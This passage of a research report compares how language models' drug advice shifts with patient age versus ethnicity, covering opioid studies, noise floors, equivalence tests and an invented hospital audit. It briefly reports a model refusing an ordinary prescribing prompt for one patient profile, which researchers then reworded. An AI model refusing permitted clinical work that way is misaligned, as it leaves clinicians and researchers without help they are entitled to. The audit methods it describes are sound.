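| Middle-aged | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Elderly | 1 | 5 | −4 |

Ignoring the signs, the average net scores are:

ethnicity: (9 + 4 + 7 + 7 + 9 + 6 + 3) ÷ 7 = 6.4

age: (5 + 3 + 0 + 4) ÷ 4 = 3.0

Stating an age changed nearly as many opioids as stating an ethnicity, with averages of 6.0 and 6.7 when every opioid that changed counts as one, whatever the direction. Ethnicity seems to matter about twice as much in the net score because increases and decreases cancel out there, and they cancel far more often for age.

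This model is also atypical. In the GPT-2 and Mistral models trained on HC4, the average net scores for age and ethnicity are about equal, at 2.0 to 2.3, and age changed more opioids than ethnicity did (about seven versus five in GPT-2, and 6.5 versus four in Mistral). Of all nine models, three have a clearly larger average net score for ethnicity, three have about equal scores, and the three trained on SlimPajama have a slightly larger score for age.

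In the Llama model, the label "White" also made four opioids more likely and one less likely, so part of the ethnicity effect may come from naming any ethnicity. Medical cases nearly always state the patient's age but often leave out ethnicity, which makes "a 39-year-old white woman" a slightly unusual opening. In the GPT-2 model trained on SlimPajama, "White" and "Black or African American" both have a net score of −7. A researcher who tested only the second label could have reported a bias against Black patients, even though the two labels have the same net score.

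One rough correction is to compare each group with a reference group instead of the neutral prompt. In the Llama model, with "White" as the reference, the other six labels differ from it by an average of 4.0. With middle age as the reference, the other three ages also differ by an average of 4.0, so the apparent gap between ethnicity and age disappears. But with the elderly as the reference, the average for age rises to 6.7. Because the result depends so much on the choice of reference, we can't use it to tell which attribute matters more.

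The ethnicity test also used more cases than the age test (72 against 65), and its significance threshold for each opioid was stricter (about 0.0008 against 0.0014) because it had more labels to test. The extra cases roughly offset the stricter threshold. The choice of labels matters more, because the four age groups include both extremes of life. A test that compared patients in their forties with patients in their fifties would probably have found much less. The example prompt in the paper also misspells one ethnicity label as "pasific islander". If the tested prompts did too, that group's scores may partly reflect the misspelling.

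### Race and sex in current models

Larger models have also reacted to ethnicity. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. According to *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, the *Nature Medicine* study found differences by race, income, housing status and LGBTQIA+ identity that had no medical support. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, and found gaps between combinations of sex and race.

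The latest results on pain treatment are more reassuring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations in November 2026. A configuration is one model with one setting, such as step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but not the companies' strongest models.

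The researchers used six cases of acute pain they had prepared with the help of a language model, plus 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinical expert. Each patient was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. Some prompts gave these details directly ("a 38-year-old Black woman") and others conveyed them through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. For the Q-Pain cases, the models decided whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high.

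Young and Matthews compared every other group with White men given the same case, for a total of 1,386 comparisons. No difference was significant after they corrected for the number of tests with a method that limits the expected share of false positives among significant findings. Before correction, 25 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. About 69 would be expected if the tests were independent and race and sex had no effect, but the tests are not independent because they share the same White male patients.

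Six differences remained under a looser correction applied within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The effect was weaker when only a name conveyed race. Young and Matthews suggest that companies may have trained their models to respond carefully to prompts that explicitly include a protected attribute, but they did not test this.

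The results limit how large any remaining bias in pain ratings could be. In the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference was 0.17 points on the 10-point scale, too small to matter to a patient. The results on opioids are less precise. More than half of the configurations tested on Q-Pain offered an opioid to White men at least 95% of the time, which left little room for any other group to receive one more often. Offering an opioid was also the right answer in all 50 cases, so the test couldn't show whether a model withholds opioids correctly.

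In these cases, the choice of model and set-up affected the dose much more than the patient's race did. Gemma 3 12B chose the high dose for 6% of White men, and Llama 3.2 3B chose it for 93%. Gemma also chose the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when it ran on a commercial service than when it ran in compressed form on the researchers' own computer.

In a pilot for the study, the prompt included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61 to 100% of answers. Race could hardly affect a copied rating, so the researchers removed the patient's rating from the prompt and described the patient's behaviour instead. A test of age could fail in the same way if the prompt revealed the answer.

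Gemma 3 seemed to rate every group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Young and Matthews used two names for each group, and the difference came almost entirely from one of the White men's names, Greg Baker. It nearly vanished when the comparison was Todd Walsh, the other name. Names also hint at a person's generation, so a test that uses names without stating an age may change the patient's apparent age along with their ethnicity.

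Young and Matthews gave each case a single age, so their study can't show whether age would have had a larger effect than race. The NHS medication review found nearly equal scores for White, Asian and Black patients, but it didn't change any patient's age either.

### Answer options and guidelines

*Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) shows how a yes-or-no test can miss bias when a model almost always says yes. In the original Q-Pain tests in 2021, GPT-3 refused pain treatment to Black women with a probability of 26.6% and to White men with a probability of 24.8%. On the ten Q-Pain cases about pain after surgery, GPT-4o-mini's average probability of refusing is about three in a million, so its yes-or-no answers can't differ much between groups.

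The team therefore looked at how long an opioid supply the models chose. The original question offered one week (low) or four weeks (high), and the expert's answer was always one week. They then added two options, a two-week supply and "none of the above", and left the cases unchanged. Each of the ten cases had eight versions, for the same four races and two sexes, making 80 prompts. They also ran every test with relevant passages from 77 guidelines and guideline articles on care around surgery, which a search program selected for each case. This technique is called retrieval. The table shows how often each model chose the one-week supply:

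| Model | Two options | Four options | Two options, with guidelines | Four options, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 68% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 59% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0% | 88% | 63% |

The extra options lowered accuracy by an average of 21 points without guidelines and 14 points with them. Race made much less difference. With four options, GPT-4.1-mini moved away from the one-week supply for 30% of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and 40% of White patients. There were only 20 prompts per race, so the gap is two answers and could easily be due to chance.

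The team also added details such as mental illness and long-term pain to the cases, which gave 1,600 prompts for each set of options. In these larger tests, only Llama without guidelines showed a significant difference by race and sex, and it was small. Guidelines removed the difference, perhaps partly because they led Llama to give usable answers. Without them, a quarter of its answers to the four-option question contained no clear dose.

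The guidelines clearly help the two weakest models, but the test can't show how much their judgment improved. One week was always the right answer, so a model that had only become more cautious with everyone would also have scored higher. When Roy and colleagues reversed the order of the passages, GPT-5.4's share of correct yes-or-no decisions fell to 86%.

Retrieval would need a different design for age. Roy and colleagues left the patient's name and demographic details out of their search, which is sensible if race should make no difference. A search that left out age could return advice for 40-year-olds when the question is about an 85-year-old. The team plans to store each guideline's target population with its text, which would help a system choose the right advice for the patient's age.

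The answer options also matter more for age than for race, because the right adjustment for an older patient is often a smaller dose of the same opioid. If the test offers only a low and a high dose, and the low one already suits a 40-year-old, a model cannot choose a smaller dose for an 85-year-old. A model that took the older patient's age into account would then get the same score as one that ignored it.

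### Measured noise floors

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor of a clinical agent, a program that uses a language model for a series of steps such as sorting patients, ordering tests and prescribing. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times, unchanged, and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions.

The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons (374 of 4,320). The rate was lowest for sending the patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs such as opioids (17.9%). The instructions gave no criteria for advising caution, which probably made that decision less stable. Across six models from five companies, the overall noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

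Young and Matthews cite a study in which adding demographic details changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. That rate lies within the range of noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured. The tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the 20.3% was all noise, but the number means little unless the researchers also rerun the unchanged questions. In Young and Matthews' own study, changing the patient's race or sex changed an answer only slightly more often than asking the same question again did, by a median of half a percentage point.

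Omar, Soffer and colleagues reran 100 of their cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that individual answers could still have changed between runs. A model could recommend a scan in 40% of cases every time but choose different patients.

A low rate of changed answers is not proof of fairness either. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

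expected rate of changed answers = average of the two noise floors + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends an opioid to 50% of 45-year-olds and 40% of 78-year-olds with the same injury, and that these probabilities are the same in every case. For a probability p, the noise floor is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for the younger patients and 48% for the older ones. The expected rate of changed answers between the two ages is the average of these floors (49%) plus the squared difference between the two probabilities (1%), or 50%. This equals the noise floor for the 45-year-olds, even though the model recommends an opioid to the older patients ten percentage points less often.

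A researcher can detect the effect by also recording the direction of each change. In 1,000 such cases, the model would recommend an opioid only for the younger patient in about 300 and only for the older one in about 200. If age had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a test that compares them, which needs only one answer per case at each age. This test can still miss effects that go in opposite directions and cancel out. That is more likely for age than for ethnicity because good advice for older patients can mean more treatment in some cases and less in others.

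Running each prompt several times and taking a majority vote also reduces the noise, by 39% with five runs. Turning off random word choice removed the noise entirely in three of four models run on the researchers' own computers, but an online model's answers still varied.

### Studies that tested both age and race

*Dr. Bias* (2025) had imaginary patients of different ages, ethnicities and sexes ask language models medical questions. This design could in principle compare age and ethnicity effects directly, but the study measured the wording of the answers, such as how easy they were to read, and not which drugs the models suggested. Its main results concern ethnicity and sex. For example, Indigenous and intersex patients received answers that were harder to read. Even full results for age would be weak evidence about prescribing, because a more complex answer to an older person might be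 a fault or might reflect more complicated treatment.

The clearest contrast between age and race comes from emergency triage. Young and Matthews describe a 2026 audit in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which Jarrett and colleagues judged changes in a patient's priority against patients' outcomes. The audit found harmful changes linked to age, homelessness, substance use, psychiatric history and frequent visits, but not to race, language or insurance.

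This finding on age is more informative than a simple difference in advice because it uses patient outcomes, which can separate helpful changes from harmful ones. Outcomes are an imperfect guide, though, because they depend partly on the care patients received. If a researcher changes only the age in a record, the recorded outcome is still that of the real patient at their real age. The finding also concerns how soon a patient is seen rather than which drug to prescribe.

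*Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* describes an age effect in more detail, though it did not compare age with race. A model read notes on pairs of children and decided which child was more urgent. When the infant in a pair was sicker than the adolescent, the model was right nearly 90% of the time. When the adolescent was sicker, it was right only half the time, no better than chance. The tendency to judge the younger child more urgent seemed to grow with the age gap.

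The model seems to have taken a sound rule too far. Babies can become dangerously ill quickly, and doctors treat a fever in a newborn as an emergency. But the notes also described each child's condition, and the model should have given a seriously ill teenager priority over an infant with a minor complaint. There is hardly any sound rule about race for a model to exaggerate.

The same model did at least as well as the nurses' standard urgency scale at predicting which child would need longer intensive care and which would die within 30 days. It did worse at predicting hospital admission, getting 85% of pairs right compared with the scale's 91%. These averages would not have shown how often the model overlooked the sicker adolescent.

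### When guidance differs by ethnicity

For most treatment decisions, a patient's ethnicity should make no difference. Doctors call it "race-based medicine" when a practice treats race as if it were a biological fact about the patient. Young and Matthews cite a 2023 study in which Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based ideas, five times each. Every model repeated some ideas that doctors had already rejected. The kidney formula described earlier is the best-known calculation from which doctors have removed race.

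Some official advice still uses ethnicity, however. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets NHS treatment guidelines, has a rule for high blood pressure that uses both age and ethnicity. Under its 2019 guideline, this is the first drug for patients without type 2 diabetes:

| Patient | Under 55 | 55 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Of Black African or African-Caribbean family origin | Calcium-channel blocker | Calcium-channel blocker |
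| Of any other family origin | ACE inhibitor or angiotensin receptor blocker | Calcium-channel blocker |

A model that follows this guideline suggests different first drugs for a Black patient and a White patient at age 40, but the same drug for both at 70. Its suggestion changes between those ages for the White patient but not for the Black patient. An audit would therefore mark correct answers as wrong if it counted every difference by ethnicity as bias or required every patient's drug to change with age.

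Doctors disagree about rules like this. In trials, ACE inhibitors have lowered blood pressure less on average in Black patients than in White patients, which is the main argument for starting with another drug. Critics say that responses vary widely within each group and overlap between groups, so a patient's ethnicity is a poor predictor of their response. They add that "Black" covers people with very different ancestry and that social conditions may explain part of the average difference. The critics have a good case, especially since a doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure after a few weeks and change the drug.

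Supporters of using ethnicity to choose drugs sometimes cite BiDil, a heart failure drug that the FDA approved in 2005 for patients who identify as Black. The main trial found that BiDil lowered deaths, but the trial enrolled only Black patients, so it did not show that the drug works less well for anyone else.

The argument for using ancestry is stronger when ancestry is linked to a known gene variant. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause a severe and sometimes fatal skin reaction in people with the variant HLA-B\*15:02. The variant occurs mainly in people with Asian ancestry, so the US label calls for testing patients from higher-risk groups before they start the drug. But "Asian" is a crude guide, because more than 15% of people in parts of South-East Asia carry the variant, compared with fewer than 1% in Japan and Korea. A genetic test is a better guide than ethnicity, just as a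 blood test of kidney function is a better guide than age.

Among painkillers, codeine is the most relevant case because the genes that make people turn it into morphine unusually fast are more common in some populations, including North African and Middle Eastern ones. Ancestry would therefore justify, if anything, more caution with codeine. Yet the Llama model trained on HC4 made all nine opioids, including codeine, more likely for "Middle Eastern or North African" patients. Current guidelines give no reason to offer opioids in general more readily to this group, so the +9 is hard to justify medically.

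### Why a larger age effect is not a larger bias

The difference between age and ethnicity is mainly in what a fair model should do. Under the age-conditional standard, a researcher has to compare two differences:

error in adjustment = difference in the model's advice − difference that guidance supports

Ethnicity usually doesn't justify different advice, so any difference beyond noise is an error. Age often does justify a difference, so the error is how far the model's gap is from the right one. Suppose a model suggests long-term naproxen to 70% of patients aged 45 with knee pain and 30% of those aged 78, a gap of 40 points. Pharmacists who review the same cases think the drug suits 70% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones. The gap should have been 50 points, so the model's was 10 points too small. Suppose the model also suggests the drug to 70% of White patients and 62% of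 Black patients with the same medical details. That whole 8-point gap is an error. The age gap is five times as large as the ethnicity gap, but the errors are about the same size, at 10 and 8 points.

The same reasoning applies to small effects. A model that suggested naproxen equally often at 45 and 78 would not make any of the 50-point adjustment. For low-dose aspirin after a heart attack, however, a 10-point difference between those ages is as hard to defend as one between White and Black patients.

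This also makes age harder than race for developers to handle. They can train a model to ignore race in all but a few treatment decisions, and the small race effects in Young and Matthews' study suggest that such training may work for pain. For age, the model has to learn which decisions it should affect, in which direction and by how much.

Researchers who build audits face the same problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues' test system lists in advance which differences would be medically defensible for each attribute and decision, and excludes those combinations from claims of bias. This removes few decisions for ethnicity, but for age it would remove many of the most important drug choices, so the audit could not show whether the model had adjusted them too much or too little.

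A fair comparison of age and ethnicity would therefore start with cases in which guidance recommends the same treatment regardless of either. A researcher could describe a patient who has just had a heart attack, has normal kidneys and has never had a serious bleed, and change only the patient's age (45 or 78) and ethnicity (White or Black) between prompts. Guidance supports aspirin for all four patients, so if how often the model suggested it differed more by age than by ethnicity, the model would be more biased by age in that decision.

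## How to check a clinical system for unjustified age differences

A hospital can test an AI system against the age-conditional standard before buying it. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two chatbots, assistants A and B, that suggest painkillers and other common drugs to its doctors. The hospital, the assistants and their results are invented, but the guidance is real.

### Drug decisions and the guidance at each age

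The hospital first picks a few drug decisions that are common or dangerous to get wrong. It includes some for which guidance changes with age and some for which it doesn't, so that the test can catch both missed adjustments and unjustified differences.

Clinicians then record, for each pair of ages, whether guidance on suggesting the drug differs. They do this before anyone sees the system's answers, because afterwards it is easy to think of a medical reason for almost any difference.

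| Decision | 8 and 45 | 45 and 78 | 8 and 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen for a few days after a sprain, in a patient who takes no other medicines | Same | Same | Same |
| Codeine for a broken collarbone, when paracetamol and ibuprofen have not been enough | Differs | Same | Differs |
| Daily naproxen for months for knee arthritis | Not tested | Differs | Not tested |
| Low-dose aspirin after a heart attack | Not tested | Same | Not tested |

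The clinicians list doses and acceptable warnings separately. The 8-year-old's ibuprofen dose depends on weight, the 78-year-old should start codeine at a lower dose, and an extra warning about stomach bleeding is reasonable at 78.

The group should include specialists in both children and older people. Bellibatlu and colleagues had one clinician, a geriatrician, review four draft ranges of acceptable actions for their test system, and two were outside her specialty. They also left age off their list of medically defensible differences. Older patients sometimes get too little urgency in triage and too much intensive treatment at the end of life, so excusing a difference in either direction would hide a known harm. Recording guidance for each drug and pair of ages avoids this problem, because reviewers can then accept withholding codeine at 8 without also accepting withholding ibuprofen at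 78.

Each case has to make sense at every age tested, for example an ankle sprained by tripping on a kerb. The hospital can keep everything else identical for the 45- and 78-year-olds, including weight and kidney function. The 8-year-old's weight has to be different, so comparisons with the 8-year-old can't completely isolate the effect of age. A clinician should read each case at each age and remove any that seem odd.

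### Choosing the age cue

The simplest age cue is a number, which is precise and matches hospital records. A word such as "elderly" is vaguer and may also suggest frailty. If assistant B recommended ibuprofen for most 78-year-olds but for far fewer patients described as "elderly", the hospital should report the two results separately, because doctors use both in their notes.

A chatbot can also infer a user's age from how they write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this with 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose ages and other characteristics were recorded. They placed each conversation before a new question, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom. A doctor had checked that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on who was asking.

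Kearney and colleagues tested two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and both were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor than younger users with the same symptoms. When Andreadis and colleagues stated the patient's age to GPT-4, it recommended urgent care more often at 75 than at 25. The two studies used different models and questions, so the way the models learned the patient's age may not explain the opposite results. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical questions on which each model was least certain, which probably made it easier for the conversation to change the answer. Some users in those conversations may have stated their age outright, and older users may have talked about different subjects.

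The evidence on how much the cue matters is better for race and gender than for age. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels as cues in 14.8 million prompts to three models. It measured how each cue shifted the answers to a set of questions, compared with no cue. With the same cue, the shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Between different cues for the same race, the correlation was only about 0.66, so the shifts depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signalled. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than White users with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

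Tonneau and colleagues did not test age, but a hospital should assume that different age cues can also produce different results. It should start with the cue that will appear most often in the system's input. For a tool that reads medical records, this is a numerical age or a date of birth. For a chatbot that patients use at home, the test should also include indirect signs, such as a mention of homework or retirement, with several versions of each so that one odd phrase doesn't determine the result.

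### Running the prompts and scoring the answers

The hospital writes 500 sprain cases for the ibuprofen decision and 500 fracture cases for the codeine decision, and collects one answer for each case at each age. It also reruns 50 of the cases ten times, unchanged, to measure the noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring noise for each decision and at both values of the attribute, and running the prompts in random order. If the hospital ran all the prompts for 45-year-olds on Monday and all those for 78-year-olds on Friday, a model update in between could look like an effect of age.

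The prompts must also stay identical apart from the age. Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded a result from a small pilot because they could not tell whether the patient or a reworded prompt had caused it. Advice on caution with controlled drugs had changed in three of four cases when the patient was a Black woman on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, instead of a privately insured White man. The model had refused the original prescribing prompt for the White man, so the researchers had reworded it.

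For each answer, the scorers record whether the assistant named the drug, recommended it or advised against it. They count a drug as recommended if the assistant offers it as a suitable option. A warning attached to a recommendation, such as "take it with food", goes in a separate column. These are the invented results for two of the four decisions:

| Assistant | Drug | Age | Named | Recommended | Advised against |
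|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Codeine | 8 | 60% | 45% | 15% |
| A | Codeine | 45 | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| A | Ibuprofen | 45 | 90% | 85% | 5% |
| A | Ibuprofen | 78 | 90% | 55% | 35% |
| B | Codeine | 8 | 25% | 0.4% | 24.6% |
| B | Codeine | 45 | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| B | Ibuprofen | 45 | 90% | 84% | 6% |
| B | Ibuprofen | 78 | 90% | 83% | 7% |

Assistant A recommends codeine to nearly half of the 8-year-olds, and it recommends ibuprofen far less often at 78 than at 45, although guidance supports ibuprofen at both ages. A test based on mention rates would miss both problems, because A mentions each drug equally often at the two ages being compared. Assistant B mentions codeine 35 percentage points less often for children than for adults, but this gap is harmless because B almost never recommends codeine to a child.

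The hospital reports two rates. The first applies to ibuprofen, for which guidance is the same at 45 and 78:

unjustified-difference rate = (cases where only the 45-year-old gets the drug − cases where only the 78-year-old does) ÷ all cases

Assistant A: (170 − 20) ÷ 500 = 30%

Assistant B: (37 − 32) ÷ 500 = 1%

B's advice changed with age in 69 of the 500 cases (14%). Most of those changes would be noise if B's noise floor were also about 14%. Subtracting the number of changes in one direction from the number in the other removes most of the noise, but it can also hide real effects that go in opposite directions, so the hospital should publish both counts. It should not average the rate over several drugs, because suggesting too little aspirin at 78 could then cancel out suggesting too much naproxen.

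For codeine, guidance differs between the child and the adult:

missed-adjustment rate = cases where both the child and the adult get the drug ÷ cases where the adult does

Assistant A: 210 ÷ 250 = 84%

Assistant B: 2 ÷ 250 = 0.8%

Cases in which neither patient gets codeine do not count, since there is nothing to adjust. Assistant A also recommended codeine for the child but not the adult in 15 cases, and the hospital should list these errors separately.

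Before the test, the hospital set limits of 5 percentage points for unjustified differences and 5% for missed adjustments. System A exceeds both limits, while system B stays within them. Some hospitals would want a much stricter limit for codeine in children.

### How many cases a test needs

A researcher can work out the number of cases from the smallest gap worth finding:

n = (2.80 × s ÷ d)²

Here d is the gap and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two answers to a case. Each answer is scored 1 if the assistant recommends the drug and 0 if it doesn't. The figure 2.80 gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Young and Matthews rearrange the same formula to calculate the smallest gap their study could reliably detect.

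Suppose that an assistant recommends a drug to 50% of one age group and 60% of another, and that the answers are independent of each other. Then s is √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.70, and:

n = (2.80 × 0.70 ÷ 0.10)² = 384

A slightly more cautious formula gives 388, so the test needs about 390 independent answers at each age. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% requires about 1,560 at each age. Using the same cases at both ages reduces the number needed if the two answers to each case tend to agree. For assistant B's ibuprofen advice, s is about 0.37, so 500 cases are enough to detect a gap of about 5 points.

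Running ten cases 39 times each also produces 390 answers, but they are not independent. If a model recommends codeine for one broken collarbone, it will probably do so again for the same one. The usual correction is:

effective number = answers ÷ (1 + (runs per case − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between answers to the same case. With r = 0.8, the 390 answers are worth 390 ÷ 31.4, or about 12 independent ones. In the noise study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the main model gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of 96 combinations of case and decision, so for most of them the last nine runs added almost nothing.

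Young and Matthews ran into this limit in the first part of their pain study, which had 30 or 60 pairs of answers for each group of patients but only six cases. If race has no effect, each case is equally likely to favour either group, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Only two of these favour the same group every time, so even a perfectly consistent result has a p-value of 2 ÷ 64, or 0.031, which is not significant after correcting for seven comparisons. Treating each case as one observation, the researchers could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

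Rewording a case does not make it a new one. Wang and colleagues reworded 66 legal scenarios to make 1,000 questions, but calculated the uncertainty from the 66 scenarios. A hospital can also calculate uncertainty from its distinct cases, and can create more of them by changing the injury, the patient's other illnesses and the drugs already tried.

Detecting rare but dangerous errors also takes many test cases. If an assistant never recommends codeine in 300 different cases about 8-year-olds, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

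### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose assistant A's vendor tests ibuprofen on only 20 cases. The assistant recommends it to both patients in 13 cases, only to the 45-year-old in four, only to the 78-year-old in one and to neither in two. The gap is 15 points and the p-value is 0.375, so the vendor could truthfully report no significant difference by age. But the 90% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 33 points, which includes the 30-point gap the hospital found.

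*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which is about how to show that a shrunken model still performs like the original, notes that a small enough test can't detect anything. An equivalence test avoids this problem. The researcher sets a margin in advance, which is the largest difference that would be acceptable. The system passes only if the data show that the true difference is smaller than the margin, which in practice means that the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie within it.

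With 500 cases, assistant B's 1-point gap for ibuprofen has a 90% interval of about −2 to 4 points. The whole interval lies within the hospital's margin of 5 points either way, so B passes. The test would need about 470 cases to give a system as consistent as B, with no true age gap, an 80% chance of passing.

The choice of margin can decide whether a comparison passes. Of the 238 comparisons of opioid offers that Young and Matthews made on the Q-Pain cases, 229 passed with a margin of 10 percentage points but only 170 with a margin of 5. Clinicians should set the margin according to the harm a difference could do. A five-point difference may be acceptable for ibuprofen after a sprain, but for aspirin after a heart attack it would mean that one in 20 older patients missed a recommendation that a younger patient would get.

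### Instructions to be fair

If a system shows unjustified age differences, the easiest correction is to add an instruction such as "do not discriminate by age". In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested similar instructions for race and gender. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each model's answers with those it gave when the prompt left out race and gender.

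The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups but moved the answers further from the blind ones, so a model apparently can't ignore a fact just because someone tells it to. On a log-odds scale, GPT-4.1's answers were on average 3.85 units from its blind answers without an instruction, 4.85 when told not to discriminate and 9.24 when told to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender.

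Letting the model send the question, without race and gender, to a fresh copy of itself worked better. But GPT-4.1 did this in only 24% to 35% of cases when told to ignore those details or to imagine not knowing them. For drug advice, a developer could build in a step that removes the patient's age before sending the question to a fresh copy, and use it only for decisions that clinicians have marked as the same at every age, such as aspirin after a heart attack in adults. In the codeine case, hiding the age would remove the one fact that shows the drug is unsafe for the child.

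Instructions can also make a model add demographic details that are missing from the question. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (Mardian and Liu, August 2026) tested 47 models on 500 medical exam questions from each of four sets. Adding one sentence about equity raised the share of answers with such details from 0.7% to 33.1%, and the share rose in every model. A neutral instruction of similar length had much less effect. Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the equity sentence was worded.

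Most of the additions were harmless. About 91% were general statements about a population, such as which groups have a disease more often, and only 0.7% of all answers attached an invented detail to the patient. But in 2.4% of answers, the added material changed the model's choice, almost always to a wrong option. One question described a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in her neck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed it correctly without the equity sentence, but when the sentence was included, the model discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and chose the wrong thyroid disease.

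Accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, so the overall harm was smaller than the 2.4% suggests. Some of the affected answers may have been wrong anyway, or the sentence may have improved other answers. Mardian and Liu also used language models to score the answers, though a second model checked those that seemed most serious.

The added details mostly concerned race and income, and the study did not test an instruction about age. But a sentence about fairness to older people could plausibly cause a model to add details that the prompt did not give, such as that a 78-year-old is frail or lives alone. The hospital should therefore count invented patient details in its test, and repeat the whole test after any change to the instructions. For example, if it tells assistant B to treat all ages equally, and the ibuprofen gap stays at 1 point while missed adjustments for codeine rise from 0.8% to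 12%, the instruction has made B less safe.

Wang and colleagues found that the opposite instruction, which encourages models to look for group differences, helped them identify real ones but also led them to identify differences where there were none. The factual-floor prompt, guideline retrieval and step-by-step reasoning also have limits for age. Ordinary software that checks the assistant's answer before a doctor sees it would be more dependable for a few firm rules, such as no codeine under 12, but it can't restore a drug that the assistant has wrongly left out.

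### Training for counterfactual fairness

A developer can also change the model itself. An earlier proposal, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, trains a medical model to give the same answer whatever the patient's gender, race or ethnicity. It works in four steps:

1. A stronger "teacher" model answers a medical question that contains no demographic details.
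2. The teacher adds a randomly chosen gender, race or ethnicity to the question.
3. The model in training answers the new question twice, and a program picks the answer closer in meaning to the teacher's.
4. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one.

Poulain and colleagues used about 1,500 questions and four models with seven to nine billion parameters. The training narrowed the differences between groups in tests of pain treatment, referrals and triage, with no major loss of accuracy on 500 research questions. They warn developers to first check each question for justified differences, such as those related to pregnancy.

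Applying this method to age without such exceptions would be dangerous. For example, if the neutral question described a broken collarbone that still hurt after paracetamol and ibuprofen, the teacher would probably answer as if for an adult and suggest codeine. A program would then add "8-year-old" to the question and reward the answer closest to the teacher's, so the model would learn to suggest codeine for children. It could also learn to suggest adult doses for them. This training would lower the unjustified-difference rate but raise the missed-adjustment rate.

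A safer version would use the clinicians' table. Training could reward the same recommendation at two ages when the guidance is the same for both. If the guidance differs, each age would need its own reference answer, and a clinician would have to check the dose, because a program that compares meanings may rate 15 and 150 milligrams as nearly the same.

More recent work has included age. *FairLLaVA* (2026) trains a model that interprets chest X-rays and narrows gaps by race, age and gender between patients with the same finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Narrowing these gaps is a reasonable aim when detecting the fluid, but not when choosing a drug to treat it.

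### What to ask a vendor

A clinician or regulator should ask the vendor to show:

- the drug decisions tested, the guideline behind each one, and the specialties of the clinicians who recorded the guidance before the test
- the number of separate cases as well as the number of answers
- how often the system recommended, advised against and named each drug at each age
- the rates of unjustified differences and missed adjustments, with confidence intervals and the limits set in advance
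- the results for each age cue that the system will meet in use
- the exact model, instructions and settings tested

The settings can change the advice considerably. When Young and Matthews switched on reasoning in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it offered opioids in the Q-Pain cases 9 to 13 percentage points less often. A test of one set-up therefore doesn't show that another is safe. Companies can also update an online model without changing its name, so the contract should require the vendor to announce changes and repeat the test.

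The vendor should have to prove that the differences are small. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes this for companies that set prices by algorithm. It uses an equivalence test, which a company fails unless its data show that the gap is within the regulator's tolerance. Under an ordinary significance test, a vendor has an incentive to use few cases, because a small test is less likely to find a problem. An equivalence test reverses that incentive, and it would also give US hospitals better evidence when they carry out their legal duty to look for discrimination in the tools they use.

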